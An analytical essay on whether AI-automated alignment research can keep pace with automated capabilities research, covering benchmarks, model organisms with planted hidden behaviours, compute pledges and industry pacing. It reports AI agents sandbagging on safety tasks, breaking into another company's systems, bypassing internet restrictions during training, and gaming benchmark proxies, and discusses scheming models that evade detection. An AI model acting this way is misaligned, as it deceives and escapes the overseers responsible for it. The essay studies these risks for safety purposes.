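*D* may be large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but progress would still be slow if each further step in capability needs many times more compute than the last. They think the current approach to AI could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Compute could also become harder to add. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

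Even some dramatic forecasts would leave years for alignment if *D* is large. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks capabilities might make a thousandfold leap in a single year. If that means effective compute, it is about three years' progress at the rate Genewein and colleagues give, so *c* would be 3. A window of ten years at the old pace would then last 40 months. Davidson does not find his estimate reassuring, because he thinks this is when it is most important to go slowly.

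Alignment may also need less work than the window holds. If researchers need *W* months' worth at the old pace, they finish in time when *aD*/*c* is at least *W*, or when

*a*/*c* ≥ *W*/*D*.

With *D* = 24 and *W* = 12, alignment research could speed up half as much as capabilities research and still finish in time. This could happen if AI improves gradually and existing methods need only small changes for each new system. Suppose the 24 months consist of eight three-month steps, each needing one and a half months of new alignment work. With *c* = 2, each step shrinks to one and a half months, so researchers keep up even if alignment research doesn't speed up at all.

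Alignment researchers would not keep up if the work were unevenly spread across the steps. Suppose seven of the steps need almost no new work and the eighth needs ten months, because the next system can recognise every existing test. The total work is lower than before, but even with *a* = 3 the work for the eighth step takes more than three months, twice as long as the step lasts. Researchers could start early only if they foresaw the problem.

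Carlsmith pointed out that reward hacking and sycophancy slow capabilities research too, so they could also lower *c*. But once alignment researchers fix these failures, the agents become more useful for capabilities research, and *c* rises again. A scheming system that did its capabilities work well would not slow the company down at all, so alignment researchers would get the least extra time to work on scheming, the failure for which they need it most.

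## Can alignment research be made easier to automate?

Alignment research would gain more from AI if agents could do a larger share of it. That share depends partly on how capable the agents are, but researchers can also increase it by turning more alignment problems into tasks that can be scored and by preparing the tools and data that agents need.

### Benchmarks for research agents

Capabilities researchers already have many scored tasks for AI agents. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 earlier benchmarks and adds a more demanding one. Its six tasks cover most of the work of building an AI agent, from training a language model from scratch to writing the software that serves it to users. Agents get 4 to 12 hours, some basic code and no internet access. Each task has a single score. The score for the serving software is simulated income per hour of processor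 time, and a solution fails if it makes the model noticeably worse at mathematics.

An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built reference on all six tasks. The references were existing systems and published methods, so engineers who worked on these exact tasks might have done better.

Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) covers four more tasks (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). In one, the agent trains a small language model, and in another, it builds an AI judge meant to grade web apps as people would.

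Alignment research has nothing as broad. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes one large benchmark for AI safety research, but the benchmark has no tasks, method or results yet. frmsaul has in mind what Carlsmith calls number-go-up tasks, such as making models resist jailbreaks or finding flaws that someone has hidden in a model. Anyone can check the score on such tasks, so people could give these tasks even to an AI system they don't trust.

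Researchers could use the results to decide which tasks to give to which model. AI companies might also compete for the top score, which would increase demand for safety research tasks to train on. The results might also help a developer notice sandbagging. OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks, according to frmsaul. If a model did much worse on alignment tasks than its capabilities scores suggested, the developer would have a reason to investigate, although the model might just be bad at those tasks.

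### Models with planted flaws

Narrower alignment benchmarks already exist. Researchers can make a problem measurable by setting the correct answer in advance, as they do when they build a known flaw into a model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that these models are called "model organisms" after fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each version not to admit its behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

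An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned models that each had a hidden behaviour, then made ten guesses about what it was. When the agent used ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a second AI model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. Another tool, meant to make the tested model more honest by changing its internal activity, lowered it to 22.3%. Without these scores, researchers might have kept using that tool because the idea behind it sounds reasonable.

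Success also depended on how the model had acquired the flaw. The best tool led to the right answer in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the flaw from documents. It gave little advantage on models that had learned it from conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might differ from both, so a high score on planted flaws would not show that agents can find real ones.

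*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests one interpretability skill, finding the part of a model's internal activity that matches a given concept. The agent works with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into parts called features, here 131,072 of them. Given a concept such as Portuguese, the agent writes test texts, sees which features respond and submits the best one. A good feature responds to text in Portuguese but not to English text about Portuguese, and strengthening it should make the model produce Portuguese.

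The best agents scored 93 points at telling such texts apart, close to the 99 for the experts' features. The best agent scored only 31 at changing what the model wrote, compared with 58 for the experts' features. Agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements.

### Measuring research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses agreement among people to assess research decisions that have no planted answer. Safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. An AI model has to pick the better of two proposals.

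Researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions. Afterward, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with 77% agreement. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the questions on which experts disagree, and those may matter most for alignment.

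The table compares the best AI results with the references:

| Source | Field | Task | Best AI result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Capabilities | Build six parts of an AI agent | Equal or better on all six | Existing human-built systems |
| Vals AI | Capabilities | Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.823 | 0.850 (published model) |
| Vals AI | Capabilities | Build an AI judge that agrees with people | 81.5% | 93.6% (two people) |
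| Tan and colleagues | Alignment | Find the feature for a concept | 65.8 | 85.6 (experts) |
| Baig and colleagues | Alignment | Pick the better safety proposal | 60% | 77% (researchers) |

The table can't measure a gap between the fields, because the scores are on different scales and the two alignment tests used somewhat older models. It does suggest that agents struggle to match human judgement in both fields. Agents can also fall short on tasks with a clearly defined score. On Vals AI's fourth task, improving a model's answers to finance questions, the best agent reached 44.5% against a reference of 59.4%.

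### When the score improves but alignment doesn't

These benchmarks are still proxies, so agents may raise the score without making a model more aligned. Vals AI describes a harmless example in which GPT-6 Astra built a judge that looked better on the practice apps but did poorly on new ones. People could detect this by grading the new apps themselves, but they might not notice if an agent had found a way to make a model hide its deception.

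Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the same property in several ways. Suppose agents try 1,000 training methods, of which ten make models more honest and 50 only make them look more honest on one benchmark. If all 60 score well, only one in six is real. A second measure that exposes 80% of the false successes leaves ten real and ten false. A third that exposes 80% of the remaining false ones leaves ten real and two false.

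This works only if the measures have different weaknesses and the agents can't optimise against all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore held one benchmark back until the end, and Sheshadri and colleagues used only 12 of their 56 models while developing their tools. But a held-out test becomes less reliable each time researchers use its result to choose between methods.

If agents did the optimising, people could spend more time choosing what to measure. frmsaul expects researchers to work out how AI could cause harm, design new metrics and interpret surprising results. Some questions are still hard to turn into a score, such as whether a method will keep working on smarter models.

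*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends creating benchmarks for different aspects of alignment, such as honesty and stable goals, that can withstand heavy optimisation by automated researchers. One possible test is a coding problem with a planted weakness that a model could exploit to cheat. But catching a model that cheats better than people can would require planting weaknesses more complex than people can invent. The essay concludes that people will need help from AI systems they trust, and will have to keep making new benchmarks as models improve. It recommends starting now because automated researchers may soon repeat a year of today's work on alignment methods in a day, but may find it harder to replace the thinking behind a good benchmark.

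Agents can already help build benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a person states in one sentence what a benchmark should measure, and a research agent writes the tasks, solutions and grading rules. An AI judge reviews whether the benchmark measures what it should. Other agents also attempt the tasks, but the research agent never sees their results, so it can't adjust the benchmark to fit those results. An AI judge may be good enough to review a benchmark of coding skill. But whether a test really measures honesty is a fuzzy question, and people may be unable to tell whether the judge has answered it correctly.

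### Which alignment work to automate first

Cotton-Barratt sets a similar priority after dividing alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Automated alignment experiments should arrive along with automated capabilities research, so he gives low priority to speeding them up. He expects these experiments to be plentiful before the other two kinds of work are well automated, which makes it more valuable to decide what the experiments should measure or aim for.

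He gives more priority to automating conceptual research and suggests several ways to help:

- curating data on which to fine-tune models;
- building scaffolds that get more research progress out of current or future models;
- finding ways to extract more signal from existing data on conceptual research;
- building benchmarks for conceptual research, or at least identifying good ideas for them.

He calls this "somewhat fraught" because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good overall. Better conceptual research would also help people think about broader strategy for advanced AI.

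AI could do some alignment work directly, by checking training data for material that might teach bad behaviour or by watching a model during training. Companies already automate some of this work when they train a model on another AI system's feedback about its behaviour. Cotton-Barratt goes further and imagines a model that already cares somewhat about being aligned helping to decide how its own training should change it. The model could then use its full abilities to help align itself, but people would have to be confident that it was aligned enough to begin with.

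Carlsmith's idea of testing oversight methods with automated experimenters makes empirical research more important. If it works, automating experiments sooner would also mean automating conceptual research sooner. But if Cotton-Barratt is right about the overlap in abilities, capabilities research would speed up too.

### Preparing tools and data

Researchers can automate some alignment work before agents are good at choosing research ideas. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a pipeline, meaning a process people have designed, from automating the research itself, including the ideas. Its author thought the AI of the time was good enough for many safety pipelines but was much more sceptical about automating research. For example, a team could build a pipeline that writes test situations, runs a model through them and grades its behaviour. When a better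 model came out, the team could use it in the pipeline immediately.

Wehner is most enthusiastic about building such tools now, because researchers who try to automate their work will discover what goes wrong. One mundane obstacle is poor documentation. Coding assistants such as Cursor use a software package more reliably when they can index its documentation, but *Automating AI safety* reports that the safety packages its authors tried had no suitable documentation, or had it in a format Cursor couldn't index well. Its authors suggest generating the documentation automatically. This is unlikely to help capabilities research much, because other fields have little use for documentation of safety packages.

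Wehner also recommends writing detailed research proposals, so that agents need fewer insights of their own. Anthropic's two studies gave mixed evidence on how much such guidance helps.

His other suggestion is to publish internal notes, failed experiments and recordings of researchers' discussions. Papers mostly describe what worked, so they contain few examples of researchers recognising and dropping bad ideas for a model to learn from. Agents could also use the records to avoid repeating failed experiments. But anyone could train on them, and knowing when to drop an idea is useful in capabilities research too.

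### Could better judgement shorten the time available?

Some researchers want to improve the AI abilities that alignment research most needs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for example, hope to make AI able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. They accept that this may somewhat speed up AI in general.

The main objection is that capabilities research needs many of the same abilities. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, treats this skill as part of automating AI research in general. Agents are limited in both fields if they weigh evidence badly, reason poorly about unclear problems and become unreliable when there is no right answer to check. Correcting these weaknesses for the sake of alignment would raise *c*, the speed-up in capabilities research, as well as *a*,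 the speed-up in alignment research.

Training a model in a narrow skill may also have broad effects. For example, training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Telling a model to think step by step seemed like a minor change to the instructions, but it helped with many kinds of problems and motivated new training methods. A technique that improves a model's philosophy might also improve its research plans, and other people could use it for that even if its inventor did not.

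Faster progress would leave less time for safety work that AI doesn't speed up much. Campaigners for a pause need time to win support, and engineers need time to develop ways to verify how much compute others use. AI might help the campaigners write and plan, but companies that opposed a pause would have the best models and the most compute.

Lack of trustworthiness may be a bigger obstacle than poor judgement. Before people can hand conceptual research to an AI system, it has to be both good at the research and trustworthy. Companies will probably make models better at conceptual research anyway, because they want to use them for their own research, but models are still sometimes sycophantic and dishonest. So researchers might do more good by working on trustworthiness directly. For example, they could make models less likely to recognise safety tests, which would do little to speed up capabilities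 research.

Work on trustworthiness can also advance capabilities, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* predicts that alignment research will also help companies build automated researchers, since they can't use agents that keep deceiving their evaluators. It argues that if nobody could align these agents for a long time, the resulting delay would be welcome.

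frmsaul is less worried, because so much money and talent already goes into capabilities research that a safety benchmark would probably add little. This is plausible for tasks such as finding planted flaws. It is less convincing for general research judgement. If outsiders can improve it easily because companies have neglected it, companies could benefit from the same improvement.

The evidence is also mixed on whether general progress will bring these abilities anyway. Tan and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on the study's interpretability tasks and on a general index of AI ability (a rank correlation of 0.8). But Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than chance at judging safety proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests. Each model's score was uncertain by about ten percentage points, so this is only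 weak evidence that judging safety research needs separate effort.

### How much spillover would cancel the benefit?

A measure helps alignment researchers get more done before the window closes only if it raises *a* by a larger proportion than *c*. In the earlier example, AI does 60% of alignment research and 90% of capabilities research, and it works ten times as fast as people. Suppose better judgement lets AI do 70% of alignment research. The speed-up in alignment research then rises from 2.2 to 2.7, or by about 24%. The speed-up in capabilities research would rise by the same proportion if AI's share of that work went from 90% to just over 94%.

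Raising AI's share of capabilities research by about four percentage points would therefore cancel the benefit of raising its share of alignment research by ten. People do so little of the capabilities work in this example that handing a little more of their work to AI makes a large difference. The comparison is more favourable to alignment when research also depends on compute. With the earlier exponents on labour (0.55 for capabilities research and 0.8 for alignment research), AI's share of capabilities research would have to reach nearly 96% to cancel the benefit.

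The calculation assumes that people can rely on the extra alignment research. If agents got better at judging ideas but people still couldn't tell whether the agents' conclusions about safety were right, *a* would hardly rise. Capabilities researchers could test the agents' ideas by training a model, so *c* would still rise. Better judgement is therefore more likely to favour alignment if better ways of checking agents' work arrive first.

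Even if alignment research gained overall, safety work that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a pause, would have less time. If *c* rose from 2 to 2.2, the 12-month window in the earlier example would shrink to about 11 months.

The benefit also depends on what companies would have done anyway. If they were about to train the same general judgement into their models, an outside project would give both fields that judgement only slightly sooner. Alignment researchers can add more by producing material that companies have less reason to make, such as records of honesty tests that looked convincing but turned out to measure something else.

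## Can safety work be given a head start, or capabilities work be slowed?

Companies and governments can also directly change how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research, by deciding who gets to use new AI systems and when. A company could let its safety researchers use each new model first, reserve compute for them, or slow down its capabilities research.

### A month for safety first

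Wehner suggests that a company could apply each new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Suppose the new model would raise *c*, the speed-up in capabilities research, from 2 to 2.5. During the month of waiting, capabilities research makes two months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of two and a half. At the new pace, it makes up the missing half-month in 0.2 months, so the wait lengthens the window for alignment work by about six days. In general, a one-month wait lengthens it by

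1 − *c*(before)/*c*(after)

months. A model that doubled *c* would therefore give alignment researchers 15 extra days.

The wait helps safety researchers mainly by holding capabilities research back, since they could have used the new model from the first day anyway. They would gain more if the company also lent them compute for the month, but its capabilities researchers would presumably want that compute to run the previous model.

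In a race, a rival without the rule gains the same six days on the company with every model. If the company developed four such models a year, it would lose 24 days, or about a quarter of a three-month lead.

A fixed wait has a stronger effect when progress is fast. Suppose each new model represents six months of progress at the old pace. The table shows how far behind the newest model capabilities researchers would be:

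| Pace of progress | A new model every | 14-day wait | One-month wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | One model behind, a sixth of the time | One model behind, a third of the time | Always one behind |
| 6 times | 1 month | One model behind, half the time | Always one behind | Always three behind |
| 12 times | 2 weeks | Always one behind | Always two behind | Always six behind |

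Anthropic has now adopted a short head start for safety work. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experimental 14-day wait after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, but alignment and security researchers may use it. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that period. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile article about the plan, reports that he compared it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

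In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model to estimate that a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay would be shorter if a company could decide that an improvement was too small to count.

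Two weeks is enough time for some useful work. Claude Sonnet 5's 60-hour search for ways to align a stronger model could be run more than five times in that period. But two weeks is probably too short for people to study a new model's behaviour, argue about what the results mean and reach an overall safety assessment.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to its rule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents, one of which ignored an instruction in capital letters. Anthropic also decides which work counts as capabilities and which as safety, and much research is both. A voluntary 14-day wait is short enough that Anthropic might keep it up despite competition. A 90-day wait would be much harder to sustain unless rivals had to wait too, so Amodei's longer version depends on legislation.

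### Reserving compute

OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for its Superalignment team is the best-known pledge of this kind, and it failed. After Leike complained about compute in May 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. OpenAI had published no schedule or accounts that would have let outsiders notice the shortfall earlier.

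Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the pledged compute would have become a small share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If compute triples every year, as Kwa estimates, that fifth is less than 1% of the total three years later. A pledge meant to keep up with capabilities research has to be a share of current compute.

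Such a share could make a large difference. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. Suppose a company raised that share to 20%. With the earlier exponents on compute, 0.2 for alignment research and 0.45 for capabilities research, alignment research would go (20/6)^0.2 = 1.27 times as fast as before, and capabilities research (80/94)^0.45 = 0.93 times as fast. In the earlier example with a 12-month window, alignment researchers would do nearly 25 months' worth of work instead of 18.

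The company would fall behind by about 26 days a year, roughly as much as it would from the one-month wait with four models a year. But the compute would add more than six months' worth of alignment work in that window, compared with only about 1.2 months' worth from the wait. The exponent for alignment research is only illustrative, though, and more compute would help much less if the field is short of people who can judge results.

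A commitment to devote a share of compute to safety is easier to audit than a promise to be careful, because companies already record how they use their processors. But a company that wanted to look good could classify work that advances both safety and capabilities as safety work. Anthropic's 6% figure is only a measurement and doesn't commit the company to any future share.

Companies can also move researchers from capabilities to safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says Anthropic is moving a significant number of its capabilities researchers to alignment and safety, citing Amodei's November essay. If judgement is scarce, this could help more than extra compute, because it adds people to safety work and takes them from capabilities work.

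### Pauses after incidents and slowing in advance

In 2026 many people in the industry began to talk about "pacing" AI. An open letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means choosing how fast AI development goes, moving faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. He complains that nobody has agreed on how to do it, so the benefits supporters claim and the proposals opponents attack can have little to do with any real plan.

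Amodei's September essay urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Supporting the call committed the companies to little. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

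OpenAI has paused some of its training, but in response to incidents. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. By late November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*.

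Such a pause lasts until the company has fixed the problem that caused it. OpenAI's engineers had to build better restrictions on what agents could access. Those restrictions make agents safer to use for research, but they don't show how to align the next model. A scheming system that behaved well wouldn't trigger a pause, because it would cause no incident. Slowing capabilities work in advance would give alignment researchers time to work on failures that haven't happened yet.

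Anthropic's latest delay is closer to slowing in advance. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if necessary. He wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that it was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, but gave only protecting the weights as the reason. It is therefore unclear how much of the time will go to alignment.

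Using his model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run will presumably use better methods when it starts. The delay could still help with this particular AI model, because alignment researchers have longer to prepare before its training begins, but it does little to postpone later systems.

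Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its processors to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a sham. Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was important but believes Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

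Investors don't seem to have punished the company. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### A threshold for acceleration

A company could instead decide in advance what it will do if research speeds up too much. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can reach this threshold either by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through dramatic acceleration, in which AI plausibly helps the company double its fastest earlier pace.

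To count as dramatic acceleration, progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling each researcher's productivity doesn't count. Anthropic can also reach the threshold if it expects the pace of progress to double but hasn't yet observed it.

This last rule is useful because evidence of a faster pace arrives late. If the pace doubles and the company learns this from benchmark results three months later, it will already have made six months' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic admitted in a November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

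In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. When METR published its findings about October, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

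Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic in effect agreed, telling investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on the company's direction, not on what current models had done. Outsiders still can't check the decision, since Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it, and METR had to leave out the forecasts it saw.

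At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that the company records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. These plans would make fast research easier to monitor but wouldn't slow it. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

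Anthropic has finished at least one related goal early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, meant to match or beat all the outside participants in its reward programme. Here safety work gained from automation, but on a well-defined task. The system looks for ways around the filters that stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and finding them does little to show whether a model is scheming.

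### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these measures would be easier to trust if outsiders could see what happens inside a company. Amodei's first proposal in September was to embed independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They could check when a training run started, which models worked on which research, and how much compute safety researchers received. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants a law requiring them at every leading company. OpenAI has announced that it will also allow at least some form of embedded evaluation.

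Evaluators seem to be getting less access than promised. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not showing evaluators everything an employee could see, in order to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions caused the same problem for METR's assessment, which was separate from this programme.

Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk reports. He supports outside audits of the reports, but he can't see how to specify a report that a company couldn't game. An evaluator who can ask follow-up questions and look at the original data is harder to satisfy with a carefully written document. But even a well-informed evaluator can't stop a training run unless a regulator or a contract gives them that power.

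Thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining has changed over time, and has suggested using this simpler check to help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If every company published it, outsiders could compare the companies' progress in pretraining. But they would miss improvements from later training and better scaffolds, and would have to trust the companies' figures. The measure also covers only capabilities, so it can't show when alignment research has fallen behind.

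### The case against slowing

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. If AI would speed up medical research, delaying it would also make patients wait longer for treatments.

A careful company that slowed down alone might also make the outcome worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented probabilities. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when the careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, the company lowers the chance of a good outcome by dropping out. This argument depends on the company's judgement of its own carefulness, and every competitor may also consider itself careful. It also doesn't apply to a rule that slows everyone.

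Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan gives great power to a regulator without explaining who would keep the regulator honest. He adds that large companies can afford lawyers to handle complicated rules and could use those rules to keep competitors out. Leicht objects to a full pause because it might end at a worse moment than it began. If chip makers kept producing during the pause, for example, developers could resume with far more compute and advance faster than before.

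The most common objection to slowing capabilities work is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow, so they would slow down somewhat too.

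Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones, though probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk. Holding finished models back from the public for longer might preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them. But American companies could still use those models internally, so capabilities research would continue at the same pace and alignment research would have no more time.

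Lifland thinks Amodei's measures are far too weak. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on safety research, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

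Both positions depend on how much alignment work remains. If alignment researchers need only a few more months, American companies could perhaps provide that time by slowing down on their own and giving up part of their lead. If the researchers need many years, a slowdown without China would use up the whole lead and still end too soon.
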